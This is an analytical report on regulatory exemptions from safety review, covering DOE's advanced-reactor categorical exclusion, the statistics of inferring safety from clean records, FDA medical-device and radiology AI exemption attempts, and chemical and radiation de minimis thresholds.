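The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that promotes new nuclear energy, also supports exclusions for well-specified reactors but found this one too vague. It warned that qualitative conditions leave room for litigation. It suggested basing the exclusion on a 2024 draft study instead. In that study, the NRC defined ranges of plant and site characteristics and concluded that a reactor within those ranges would need no further analysis on certain issues. The Alliance's other suggestion was for the department to conduct detailed reviews of a representative range of forthcoming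 designs. Both groups want more reactors sooner, so their criticism is hard to dismiss as opposition to nuclear power.

### Past accidents and rewritten safety rules

The attorneys general, who represented 11 states and the District of Columbia, went further and argued that no exclusion is appropriate for untested reactors. Their main evidence was that developers had built only a few of the eight reactors in the record, so the department had almost no results to compare with its forecasts. Trump had acknowledged in his own order that almost nobody had deployed advanced reactors in America. The states don't all oppose nuclear power. New York has told its power authority to develop at least a gigawatt of new nuclear capacity.

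They also challenged the department's confidence in the fuel. They wrote that operators of a test reactor in Idaho had to stop one fuel test early because the fuel began to release fission products fast enough to risk exceeding off-site dose limits. This suggests that good performance under some conditions may not carry over to every design, though one bad test doesn't make the fuel unsafe.

For this and other technical points, the attorneys general relied on a 2021 report by Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists. Lyman argued that the main types of advanced reactor have different hazards. For example, sodium coolant burns on contact with air or water, and reactors with fuel dissolved in molten salt routinely give off radioactive gases that operators have to trap. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2026), which campaigns against nuclear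 power, cited the same report throughout its comments, so the two submissions are less independent on technical matters than they appear.

The Nuclear Information and Resource Service also described two accidents that the department does not discuss in its record. In 1959, blockages in the cooling system of the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California damaged about a third of the core, and radioactive gases escaped. The reactor could generate only 6.5 megawatts of electricity. The site remains contaminated, partly from rocket tests and other nuclear work there. In 1986, a fuel pebble stuck in the fueling mechanism of the German THTR-300, and attempts to free it damaged fuel and released radioactive material.

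Both reactors were old designs, and modern ones may well be safer. But the German accident began in the machinery that moved the fuel, so testing how well fuel withstands heat would not have predicted it. An agency that calls a class of reactors normally harmless should at least explain why accidents at similar reactors don't count against that conclusion.

Another of the group's objections bears on the claim that safety rules make a separate review unnecessary. Citing NPR, it reported that the department had rewritten many of its nuclear safety directives and shared them with companies without making them public. Among other changes, the new directives loosened protections for groundwater and the thresholds for investigating accidents. The requirement for a documented safety analysis is in a published regulation, separate from the directives. But if reviewers found a reactor's effects insignificant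 partly because they expected operators to follow the old directives, their findings may not hold under the new ones.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to exempt some new reactors from NEPA review as well. Lyman responded that without these reviews the public "might not even know or understand how bad things could get" (Frazin, 2026, *Federal government proposes to lessen nuclear reactor environmental reviews*). Under B5.26, the department posts its determination online within two weeks after deciding to exclude a project, so people generally learn of the decision too late to influence it.

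### The exclusion in use

Officials in Idaho soon applied B5.26 to two very small projects. On April 14, 2026, they excluded a test assembly that Aalo Atomics planned to operate at Idaho National Laboratory, according to the Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act Categorical Exclusion Determination*. The assembly would produce at most 10 watts, about as much as an LED bulb uses. Even assuming that it ran all year and that all of its radioactive noble gases escaped, officials estimated a dose of at most 0.001 millirem a year at the laboratory boundary, so an EA would almost certainly have been a waste of time.

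Even here, officials applied the exclusion more narrowly than its wording allows. B5.26 covers decommissioning, but the determination leaves any decommissioning of the assembly to a separate authorization and, if applicable, further NEPA review. The DOME assessment in the department's record had also deferred the details of decommissioning, because each reactor tested there might need a different plan.

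On April 22 the same official, Jason Anderson, signed a determination for Ward250, a 250-kilowatt reactor that the company Valar Atomics planned to run at a state energy research center near Orangeville, Utah. The Department of Energy's *National Environmental Policy Act Determination* gives more detail than one might expect of an exemption. In seven pages, it covers land, air, water, wildlife, waste and radiation, and takes up each attribute named in B5.26:

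- **Design:** Gravity-driven control rods can shut the reactor down, and its cooling after shutdown needs neither power nor an operator.
- **Fuel:** TRISO coatings serve as the main barrier to a release, in place of a conventional containment structure.
- **Inventory:** The reactor would consume less than 1% of its fissile material and contain far fewer fission products than a commercial plant.
- **Operating plans:** Valar would run it for about 12 months without refueling, let it cool for six and then decommission it.

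Officials also relied on an analysis of a maximum hypothetical accident, which showed off-site doses well below the federal guideline levels for protective action. The determination does not give the doses. Ward250 is far smaller than the 35-megawatt limit that the Clean Air Task Force proposed, and it would probably pass the group's dose test too. The determination therefore supports the department's claim that some new reactors don't need an EA. It also supports the Clean Air Task Force's complaint, because the document is in substance a short EA that nobody outside the government could comment on.

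The accident analysis assumed that the fuel coatings would work, so its conclusion depends on the quality of the fuel as well as on the reactor's small size, which is the department's best argument. The most cautious analysis would have assumed that the whole radioactive inventory would escape.

The weakest part of the Ward250 determination concerns extraordinary circumstances. It lists "uncertain effects or effects involving unique or unknown risks" as an example and states that no such circumstance is likely to cause a significant effect. The Aalo determination repeats this paragraph word for word, although Ward250 is a helium-cooled reactor and the Aalo project is a 10-watt assembly with no coolant. Neither determination explains why the risks of its project are known. Yet one purpose of Ward250 is to validate the codes and methods that engineers use to design such reactors. Errors in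 those methods may not matter much for the environment at 250 kilowatts, but they would matter more for a large reactor, and officials could use the same paragraph for a large reactor too.

The determination also came late. The department had already delivered the reactor to Utah by early March, according to the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, and parts of the April document describe construction in the past tense. Delivering a reactor is different from running it, but requiring a longer study at that stage would have been awkward.

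### After the comment period

The comment period ended on March 4. At the end of August, the Department of Energy's web page on the exclusion listed the notice, the record and the comment docket, but no response to the comments. The department had not changed the exclusion's wording either. Before adopting a 2024 exclusion for energy storage and solar projects, by contrast, it took comments for 59 days and made three clarifying changes in response, as the Nuclear Information and Resource Service pointed out. News outlets do not appear to have reported any lawsuit over B5.26.

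Two reactors in the pilot program have since achieved criticality, meaning a self-sustaining chain reaction. The first, an Antares Nuclear microreactor at Idaho National Laboratory, did so in early June, according to the Associated Press' *Advanced nuclear reactor in Idaho first to reach critical milestone, feds say* (2026). Ward250 followed on June 18, before the program's July 4 deadline, according to World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026). Iron County Today's *Ward 250 Reactor Reaches Criticality in Emery County* (2026) reports that it was the first department-authorized reactor to reach criticality outside a national laboratory.

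Ward250's demonstration was a zero-power test, which produces a chain reaction but very little heat and very few fission products. It shows that the core can sustain a reaction, but it gives almost no evidence on whether the forecast of insignificant effects is right. Testing that forecast would require months of operation at power, followed by cooling and decommissioning.

The Army consulted the Department of Energy about screening for extraordinary circumstances when it adopted B5.26 on September 1, according to Modern Action's *Notice of Adoption of Categorical Exclusion Under Section 109* (2026). The department's notice of the adoption repeats the original text, in which the department, not the Army, makes both findings.

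The Army can adopt the exclusion's wording more easily than the whole argument for it, because the department's nuclear safety rules apply only to the department's own facilities. The department wrote in its record that agencies adopting B5.26 could voluntarily require compliance with those rules or explain how other standards provide the same assurances. For an Army reactor outside the department's authority, the claim that separate safety rules make an impact review unnecessary therefore depends on which rules the Army chooses.

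## What an absence of recorded harm can show

When the Department of Energy declared advanced reactors normally harmless, it had environmental assessments for five new ones and no operating record for any of them. Suppose it had waited until all five had run for years and no significant harm had been recorded. A record like that is evidence that a whole class of activities is normally harmless, and regulators often treat it as proof, but its strength depends on the number of cases and on whether anyone would have noticed the harm.

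### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the share of projects in a class that cause significant harm. If the projects are independent, the chance that $n$ in a row cause none is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually ask how high $p$ could be before such a run became a surprise, meaning something that would happen only 5% of the time. Solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

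For large $n$ there is a shortcut. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a technology has been used n times without causing a given harm, and the uses are independent, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the chance of that harm per use at about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The rule overestimates the limit for very short records, where the exact formula is better.

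| Harmless cases in a row | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Five harmless reactors would therefore be consistent with up to about 45% of reactors in their class causing significant harm. The true rate is probably much lower, but the main evidence for that is the calculation of how little a small reactor could release, and the five cases add little to it.

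Scarlett's standard for a categorical exclusion, "considerably more often than not", takes relatively few cases to meet. Five cases with no recorded harm are just enough to conclude that most projects in the class are harmless, and 11 are enough to conclude that at least three quarters are, but showing that at least 99% are harmless takes 299. A short record can therefore meet the legal standard without ruling out a rate of serious harm that hardly anyone would accept.

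### How new technologies break the formula

The formula requires independent cases drawn from the class that the regulator wants to exempt. Early cases of a new technology are often too alike to meet this requirement. If ten machines share a design, a site and an operator, they also share any flaw that shows up only in a colder climate or with less careful staff, so ten clean records provide little more evidence than one.

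Early cases can also be too different to pool. Five reactors with five different coolants are arguably five classes with one case each, and for a single case with no recorded harm the upper bound is 95%. A regulator who pools them assumes that whatever made one safe also made the others safe.

Slow harms are a further problem, because a case counts toward $n$ only once any harm would have had time to appear. If an AI program misses a small tumor, the patient may not find out for years.

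Finally, people may not be counting the harm. Suppose that someone records only a fraction $r$ of harmful cases. The upper bound on the true rate is then roughly

$$\frac{3}{r \times n}.$$

If every harm is reported, 300 cases without a recorded harm show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of harm is at most about 1%. If only one harm in ten is recorded, the same 300 cases put the upper limit at about 10%. If nobody is recording harms, the record sets no upper limit, because it would be empty whether the technology was safe or dangerous.

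### From one unit to a thousand

A risk that is negligible for one unit can be substantial for a fleet. Suppose that each unit of a new technology has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a year. If a company deploys 1,000 units and accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident in a year is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

Over ten years it is about 63%.

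A prototype program can't show whether the accident rate is as low as 1 in 10,000 per unit per year. Ten prototypes that run for five years without an accident provide 50 unit-years of experience, which puts the upper bound on the rate at about 6% per unit per year. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 would have more than one serious accident a week. At 1 in 10,000, it would have about one a decade. The prototypes' clean record is compatible with either rate. The regulator would need about 30,000 accident-free unit-years, or 30 years of operating the whole fleet, to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000. Before deployment, the evidence has to come from other sources, such as tests of the individual parts.

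Accidents may not be independent, either. If all the units run the same software, one bad update could disable hundreds of them at once. The chance of an accident in any given year might then be below 9.5%, but the accident would be much larger.

### When to exempt anyway, and when to pay for evidence first

A weak record does not by itself justify requiring a review. By the break-even test given earlier, the regulator should still exempt a class when $p \cdot d \cdot H < c$, which means that review would cost more than the harm it is expected to prevent. If the regulator doesn't know $p$, it should use the average of the plausible values, weighted by how likely each one is.

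A regulator is deciding whether to exempt a class of 1,000 planned projects from review. A harmful project does $100 million of damage. Review costs $200,000 per project, including delay, and prevents half of the damage, so it breaks even if 0.4% of projects are harmful. The regulator thinks there is a 75% chance that the true rate is 0.1% and a 25% chance that it is 1%, for an average of 0.325%. Review would therefore prevent $162,500 of expected harm per project at a cost of $200,000, so on present evidence the regulator should exempt the class.

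The regulator could do better by exempting the first 100 projects, monitoring them closely, and requiring review of the other 900 if any of the first 100 turns out to be harmful. If the true rate of harmful projects is 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the first 100 will be harmful. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. Averaged over both possibilities, this plan saves about $33 million compared with exempting all 1,000 and never checking. This saving is the value of the information, so monitoring is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

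Information is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. If a harmful project did $10 million of damage, review would break even at a rate of 4%, and the regulator should exempt the class whichever rate is true. If it did $1 billion of damage, the regulator should review every project either way. In both cases, running a trial to guide this decision would waste money. It would also waste money if the results came after the company had built all 1,000 projects, which is a serious possibility when harms are slow to appear.

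### Irreversible harm and the cost of waiting

Monitoring helps only if someone can stop or repair the damage once it appears. Many people favor precaution when harm can't be undone. Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures to prevent environmental damage. There is also an economic argument for precaution, because a regulator who waits can still approve the technology later but may be unable to reverse the effects of approving it now.

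If one harmful project could do $100 billion of damage and the other figures stay the same, review breaks even when 4 in a million projects are harmful. By the rule of three, a regulator would need 750,000 cases without harm to rule out a higher rate. No new technology has a record that long, so a clean record is almost irrelevant to the risk of disaster, and developers need to offer a different kind of evidence.

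The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because waiting carries risks too. Strict testing of new drugs, for example, protects patients from dangerous ones but also keeps effective ones from patients who need them. If a drug would save 200 lives a year, a six-month delay would lead to 100 deaths, which are as irreversible as any the drug might cause. A rule against taking any step that might kill people would forbid both approving the drug and delaying it.

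This is a good objection to always requiring review, but it doesn't justify exemption. The regulator still has to compare the two risks, and Sunstein himself has supported extra caution about irreversible and catastrophic harms. The comparison is also harder than the drug example suggests. For a new medical product, the number of lives saved by early approval is often as uncertain as the number endangered, because both depend on how well the product works, which is what the review would examine.

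### The 2021 proposal to exempt 83 types of medical device

In January 2021 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tried to base a large exemption on a lack of recorded harm. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Before selling a new class II (medium-risk) device, a company usually has to submit a premarket notification showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. HHS proposed to end this requirement for 83 class II device types and one unclassified type.

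In *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency*, HHS started with 13 policies by which the FDA had relaxed its rules during the pandemic. These covered 221 device types, 184 of which normally needed premarket notification. For each of the 184, HHS counted the reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse event reports, from November 2010 to November 2020, before and after the emergency began.

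They found no reports for 35 types of device. Among these were a home ventilator and several types of imaging software, such as programs that look for signs of disease in chest X-rays and lung scans, flag urgent cases or help diagnose possible cancers. The American College of Radiology's *HHS Rejects Former Secretary 510k Exemption Proposals* confirms that the list included AI software for triage, detection and diagnosis.

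HHS also had a reasonable argument about the burden of review. It cited estimates of $100,000 to $4 million for preparing a submission, and the FDA's goal for reviewing one was 90 days. Some of the existing rules also looked arbitrary. The FDA exempted mercury thermometers that go in a patient's mouth but required notification for electronic ones that never enter the body. Comparing reports from before and after the pandemic waivers was a good idea in principle, since regulators rarely get to see what happens when review stops.

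The comparison was poor. *HHS withdraws proposal to exempt 84 medical device types*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, points out that new products of some of the device types still needed clearance during the pandemic. The reports therefore could not show the effect of removing the requirement. The firm's *HHS proposal to exempt medical devices from 510(k) process halted* adds that the FDA was slow to tell new suppliers how to report adverse events.

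HHS withdrew the proposal on April 16, 2021, under a new administration. HHS (2021) and the FDA gave several reasons in the withdrawal notice, the most basic being that MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device. A low count may mean only that companies have sold few of the devices. HHS knew that the number of reported harms was zero but did not know $n$, so it could not use the rule of three to calculate a bound. One of the 35 types was software that uses AI to guide the taking of medical images. The FDA had authorized the first such product in February 2020, so for that type the ten-year search covered less than ten months of possible use.

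Underreporting made the counts less reliable still. HHS had acknowledged both problems in January, but it used the counts as its only evidence anyway.

The database also misses the kind of harm that matters most for diagnostic devices. If a doctor chooses the wrong treatment because a seizure monitor gave a wrong reading, there may be no report that identifies the monitor as the cause. The law required HHS to consider whether devices would be effective as well as safe, and a count of adverse events provides little or no information about effectiveness.

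For 50 of the device types, HHS had looked only for reports of deaths. It left ordinary patient gowns off the list, apparently because of a single report of a death, but included a device type (which it had mislabeled as an implanted catheter) with 52 reports of injuries and 13 of malfunctions.

HHS had also skipped the questions that the FDA has asked about class II exemptions since 1998:

- Does this type of device have a significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks?
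- Is it well established which characteristics make the device safe and effective?
- Would users notice a harmful change in the device before it hurt anyone, or would such changes add little risk?
- Are changes to the device unlikely to move it into a different risk class?

These questions are more useful than a count of reports because they help show why a record is clean and whether it will stay that way. A torn glove is easy to see, and HHS read all 98 reports on five types of medical glove, finding mostly tears, debris and allergic reactions, with one hospital visit and no deaths. That is a much better argument for exempting gloves than the counts were for exempting diagnostic software. Even so, HHS and the FDA decided in April that the glove exemption, which had taken effect immediately, should also be reversed.

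The withdrawal doesn't show that all 84 types needed review. HHS and the FDA found only that the evidence was inadequate, and some of the simpler products might have passed the FDA's usual test if anyone had applied it. HHS had not consulted the FDA about the proposal. Device and digital health companies largely opposed it too, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Their opposition is weak evidence about safety, though, because established companies can benefit from a requirement that slows new competitors.

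### The petition to exempt radiology AI

Harrison.ai, which makes AI software for interpreting medical images, made a more careful attempt in October 2025. It asked the FDA to exempt six categories of radiology software, but only for manufacturers that already had clearance for a related product. According to the FDA's notice inviting comments (FDA, 2025), they would also have to train users, be open about how their products work and monitor those products after sale. By law, the petition would count as granted if the FDA did not respond within 180 days, so a staff shortage could have created the exemption without anyone deciding that it was safe.

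Harrison.ai argued in its petition that the existing system hurts patients because burdensome review often leads manufacturers to limit what they offer in the United States, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. This is Sunstein's point applied to software, and it may well be right for some products. But the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, as Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, so review was not keeping the technology as a whole off the market.

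The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. Harrison.ai had argued that there were few reports of adverse events for this kind of software. According to *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (Aguilar, 2026), the FDA replied that performance failures such as false positives can endanger patients, but nobody documents them as adverse events. It added that its own review may be part of the reason there have been so few reports.

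The second reply applies to any exemption for products that regulators already review. A clean record for reviewed products may not predict the record of the unreviewed products that the exemption would allow. However, if regulators could always credit review for a clean record, no record could ever justify ending review. They therefore also need independent evidence that review is catching problems.

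Carey reports that every product the FDA cleared in one category of this software over several years had first been put on hold during review. In each case, the reasons included deficiencies in how the company had tested the software's performance or in the results. Many of these companies already had clearance for a similar product, which weakens the idea that one clearance shows a company can be trusted with the next product. The holds show that reviewers regularly found gaps in the evidence, but they don't prove that the products would have harmed patients, since a company can test good software badly.

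The petition also claimed that radiologists would notice errors by looking at the images. The FDA disagreed, using breast cancer screening as an example. A doctor often can't tell without a biopsy whether the software has correctly flagged a cancer, so a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary procedure while the software still appears to be working correctly.

Monitoring after sale could have supplied the missing evidence, and the petition required it. But each manufacturer would have designed its own plan, and the FDA would have had no way to evaluate individual plans. The FDA has also recognized that its own methods for monitoring products on the market are inadequate, according to a 2024 GAO report quoted in STAT News' *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices* (2026).

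The American College of Radiology suggested conditions in case the FDA granted the petition, including continued participation in third-party registries (AuntMinnie, *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*). If such registries recorded how often hospitals used the software as well as how often it failed, they would provide the $n$ that MAUDE lacks. Registries would not solve the problem the Radiological Society of North America raised in its comments, which is that the exemption would have covered entirely new products, including ones with new architectures or data sources. The record of earlier software may reveal little about those products.

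As an alternative, the FDA pointed companies to predetermined change control plans, which let developers get specified device updates approved in advance. This reduces the burden of repeated review, but the FDA still examines the original product and the planned changes. In its response, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai maintained that it had never aimed to reduce safeguards and that a gap between the US and other countries was hurting patients.

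The FDA has since turned to newer kinds of software. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterward (FDA 2026). The paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In November Harrison.ai announced that the FDA had granted a breakthrough designation to its software for drafting radiology reports, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a product priority in review but does not exempt it from review.

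## How thresholds for "too small to matter" are set

A regulator with no record for a new product can still measure how much of a substance it releases, and exempt the product if the amount falls below a screening threshold. To set that threshold, the regulator has to decide how much risk is negligible and then work out how much of the substance would produce that risk. The calculation usually relies on data from other substances scientists have already tested.

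Agencies set different thresholds for negligible risk, as *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) shows with examples from American cancer regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency does not require cleanup of an inactive waste site if the added lifetime cancer risk is below one in a million. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration does not regulate a workplace carcinogen if a worker's lifetime risk is substantially below one in a thousand.

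### Traces from food packaging

Small amounts of chemicals migrate from packaging into food. US law treats them as food additives, so a manufacturer would normally have to petition the FDA for approval. The plastics industry asked the FDA to exempt any substance that methods sensitive to 50 parts per billion (ppb) could not detect in food. FDA's *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1995) set the threshold at 0.5 ppb of the diet, a hundredth of the industry's figure. Scientists outside the agency had discussed figures from 0.001 to 5 ppb, according to Food Safety Magazine's *How FDA's Threshold of Regulation Program Works*.

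The FDA started with 477 chemicals known to cause cancer in animals. Toxicologists measure a carcinogen's potency by its TD50, the daily dose that gives cancer to half the test animals, after correcting for tumors that would have appeared anyway, so a lower TD50 means a more potent carcinogen. When the FDA plotted the potencies on a logarithmic scale, they formed a bell curve. The agency based the threshold on the most likely potency of a newly discovered carcinogen. One commenter preferred the mean TD50, but a few very weak carcinogens would have raised the mean and made the threshold too lenient.

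The next step is to get from a dose that harms half the animals to one that harms one person in a million. The usual method assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose:

$$\text{lifetime risk} \approx 0.5 \times \frac{\text{daily dose}}{\text{TD50}}.$$

A 60-kilogram adult who takes in 1.5 micrograms a day gets 0.025 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. By this formula, the risk is one in a million if the TD50 is 12.5 milligrams per kilogram, and lower for weaker carcinogens. The FDA concluded that most known carcinogens would pose a risk below one in a million at its threshold.

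To turn the daily amount into a concentration, the FDA assumed that a person consumes 1,500 grams of solid food and 1,500 grams of liquid a day:

$$\frac{1.5 \text{ micrograms}}{3{,}000 \text{ grams}} = 0.5 \text{ ppb}.$$

Some carcinogens would exceed the one-in-a-million risk at 0.5 ppb, so the argument also depends on how likely an untested chemical is to cause cancer. Suppose one untested chemical in ten is a carcinogen, and four in ten carcinogens are potent enough to exceed that risk. Then only 4% of untested chemicals would exceed it at 0.5 ppb. The FDA gave no such percentages, but it assumed that an unstudied chemical was very unlikely to be both a carcinogen and far more potent than the typical carcinogen.

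It also assumed that the 477 chemicals were representative of all carcinogens, including undiscovered ones, which is harder to check. Scientists often choose chemicals for cancer tests because they suspect them, which may make the sample more potent than average and the threshold more cautious than it looks. But a new kind of chemical may be unlike any in the sample.

The margin is wider for harms other than cancer. In two-year feeding studies of 220 chemicals, only five had toxic effects below 1,000 ppb. All five were pesticides, and none had effects below 100 ppb, which is 200 times the threshold.

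The FDA built in other precautions. It assumed people would eat the substance every day of their lives. If a company reports only how much of it is used in the packaging, officials assume all of it ends up in the food. If a laboratory test finds none, officials use the smallest amount the test could have detected.

The FDA excluded from the exemption every substance already shown to cause cancer, however weakly, because the food additive law forbids carcinogens at any dose. An untested chemical can therefore qualify even if it is riskier than a known carcinogen that is excluded. Companies have to submit only existing toxicology data, so a company that wants the exemption has little reason to run a cancer test.

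The FDA refused manufacturers' request to decide for themselves whether their substances were below the threshold, because experts could disagree about the estimates and the agency wanted to know which chemicals were in use. It also refused to exempt whole families of chemicals based on one or two members, because toxicity can vary greatly within a family, as it does among the 75 chlorinated dioxins. The threshold therefore shortens review but doesn't eliminate it. In a pilot study, officials usually finished reviewing an exemption request in three to four months, compared with one to two years for a petition. A request cost $1,400 to $75,000 to prepare, and a petition $85,000 to $100,000. The exemption was still in the federal code in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Threshold of regulation for substances used in food-contact articles*.

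### The threshold of toxicological concern

Several companies and trade groups told the FDA that 0.5 ppb was needlessly strict, but none supplied data to support a much higher figure. The FDA said a higher threshold might be possible for chemicals shown not to cause cancer, once someone had analyzed enough of them.

In 1996 the toxicologist Ian Munro and colleagues published an analysis of 613 chemicals. They sorted the chemicals into three classes by molecular structure, from those that the body should handle easily to those that might be quite toxic. For each chemical they found the highest dose that had caused no observed harm in animals. They then took the dose at the fifth percentile of each class, meaning that 95% of the chemicals had a higher no-harm dose, and divided it by 100 for safety. In the most toxic class, the fifth percentile was 0.15 milligrams per kilogram a day, so the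 threshold for a 60-kilogram person is

$$\frac{0.15 \times 60}{100} = 0.09 \text{ milligrams a day},$$

or 90 micrograms. The thresholds for the other classes are 540 and 1,800 micrograms.

Toxicologists call this the threshold of toxicological concern, and they use it to judge an untested chemical from its structure and the amount people consume. Munro's three figures don't cover cancer caused by damage to DNA, so even the strictest is 60 times the FDA's 1.5 micrograms. In 2004 Robert Kroes and colleagues proposed a limit of 0.15 micrograms a day for chemicals whose structure suggests they could damage DNA. They also identified groups too potent for any general threshold, including certain dioxins, aflatoxin-like compounds and steroids.

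That list of exclusions is an important improvement on a single number. A statistical threshold works for chemicals that resemble those in the sample, and the exclusions remove families known to contain extreme cases, but they can't remove a family that nobody has studied.

### A contraceptive hormone in a lake

The FDA also has to consider the environmental effects of approving a drug, because people excrete drugs into sewage. FDA's *Human drugs and biologics* categorically excludes an approval that increases a drug's use from environmental assessment if the drug's estimated concentration "at the point of entry into the aquatic environment" is below 1 ppb. The agency chose this figure after reviewing earlier environmental assessments, which had found no effects on standard test organisms below that level.

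In guidance from 1998, the FDA told companies to estimate a drug's concentration by dividing its expected national use by the volume of water entering US sewage treatment plants, about 121 billion liters a day. At that volume, 1 ppb corresponds to about 44 metric tons of the drug a year, whether it is a mild painkiller or a hormone that acts at minute doses.

Kidd and colleagues (2007), in *Collapse of a fish population after exposure to a synthetic estrogen*, tested one such hormone, the estrogen used in birth control pills, by treating an entire 34-hectare lake at a research site in northwestern Ontario. They studied the lake's fish for two years beforehand, added the estrogen three times a week for about five months in each of the next three years, and followed the fish for two more years. They compared the lake with two nearby lakes that received no estrogen.

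The estrogen in the lake averaged 6.1, 5.0 and 4.8 nanograms per liter in the three seasons. The FDA's threshold of one ppb, or 1,000 nanograms per liter of water, is roughly 200 times higher. But the threshold applies to wastewater before it mixes with a river or lake, while the experiment's figures are for the lake itself. The 1998 guidance suggested that mixing usually dilutes a drug about tenfold, which would still leave a drug at the threshold about 20 times more concentrated than the estrogen in the lake.

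Within seven weeks, male fathead minnows had about a thousand times the normal level of a protein that females use to make eggs. In the spring of 2003, four of nine males had eggs developing in their testes. The population had collapsed in the fall of 2002, after the second season, because almost no young fish appeared. Before the treatment, the researchers' standard measure of the trap-net catch was 180 one year and 50 the next. By 2005 it was 0.1. The measure also varied widely in the comparison lake where they tracked numbers, from about 10 to 490, but young fish appeared there every year.

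The collapse was seen in only one species in one lake. Most fathead minnows breed in only one season, so two bad years can nearly wipe out a population. The longer-lived pearl dace in the same lake had not collapsed. The minnows recovered once the dosing stopped, according to the Chemical Institute of Canada's *Gender bender reversal for the fathead minnow*.

The experiment also does not show that birth control pills are wiping out fish in ordinary rivers. *Fish populations surviving estrogen pollution* (Wedekind, 2014) reports that the hormone is now common in surface waters at around 1 nanogram per liter. The paper is a commentary on research that found self-sustaining populations of roach in English rivers despite widespread feminization of the males. But Kidd and colleagues cite combined estrogen activity of up to 17 nanograms per liter in surface waters. Fish are exposed to all the estrogens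 in a river at once, while the FDA's exclusion considers one drug at a time.

The experiment does show that 1 ppb is not a safe general threshold. In 2016 the FDA acknowledged in guidance that drugs with estrogenic, androgenic or thyroid activity may harm aquatic life at concentrations below 1 ppb. It asks companies claiming the exclusion for these drugs to explain why no extraordinary circumstances exist. The 1 ppb exclusion was still in the code in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile. The FDA has therefore kept the threshold and relies on companies and its own staff to identify exceptions.

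### Radiation "below regulatory concern"

*Science and Its Limits* describes a proposal to set the threshold for radiation exposure at the natural variation in background radiation, about 20 millirem a year, on the theory that people already ignore differences of that size.

In July 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy for exempting practices that it considered "below regulatory concern", such as sending slightly radioactive waste to ordinary landfills or selling consumer products with small radioactive parts. The policy capped each person's dose at 10 millirem a year, or 1 millirem for practices that might expose many people, such as selling consumer products. It also capped the collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses, at 1,000 person-rem a year for each practice.

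The NRC assumed about five fatal cancers for every 10,000 person-rem. On that assumption, someone who receives 10 millirem a year for 70 years has a lifetime risk of fatal cancer of about 350 in a million, or 350 times the risk that the FDA treated as negligible in food packaging. An exempt practice that reached the collective limit would cause one death every two years.

The collective limit was there because small exposures add up across a population. If $N$ people each receive a dose $D$, and $k$ is the risk of death per unit of dose, the expected number of deaths is

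$$N \times D \times k.$$

A dose of 1 millirem gives one person a one in two million risk of fatal cancer. If all 250 million Americans received that dose every year, we would expect 125 deaths a year. No individual would have much reason to worry, and doctors could not tell these cancers from the many others. This exposure would have met the NRC's individual limit but exceeded its collective limit.

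The policy had a gap, though, because the NRC left individual doses below 0.1 millirem out of the collective total. If every American received 0.09 millirem a year, the formula would predict about 11 deaths a year, but the official collective dose would be zero. The NRC excluded these doses because their risk estimates are very uncertain, which is true. Nobody has shown that risk stays proportional to dose at such low levels, and the real number of deaths could be zero.

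Small exposures also add up across sources. Ten exempt practices that each gave the same person 10 millirem would together reach 100 millirem, the NRC's annual limit for public exposure from a licensed operation. The NRC thought it unlikely that anyone would receive the maximum from so many practices, but it could not be sure without knowing which practices it would exempt later.

Environmental groups opposed the policy, as did states that did not want radioactive waste in their landfills. The NRC suspended it in 1991 and tried to negotiate a consensus, but failed. In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress revoked the policy without finding that 10 millirem was dangerous. The act also confirmed that states could regulate low-level waste that the NRC had exempted. Many people did not accept that a federal agency could declare a risk too small for them to care about.

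A stricter international version is still in use. In 1988 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Energy Agency recommended exempting practices that expose an individual to up to about 10 microsieverts (1 millirem) a year. They considered a few times that dose trivial, but chose the lower figure because one person might be exposed to several exempt practices. They also recommended a collective limit of about 100 person-rem, a tenth of the NRC's. The IAEA's 2014 safety standards keep the individual figure but not the collective one, so exemption now depends mainly on individual dose.

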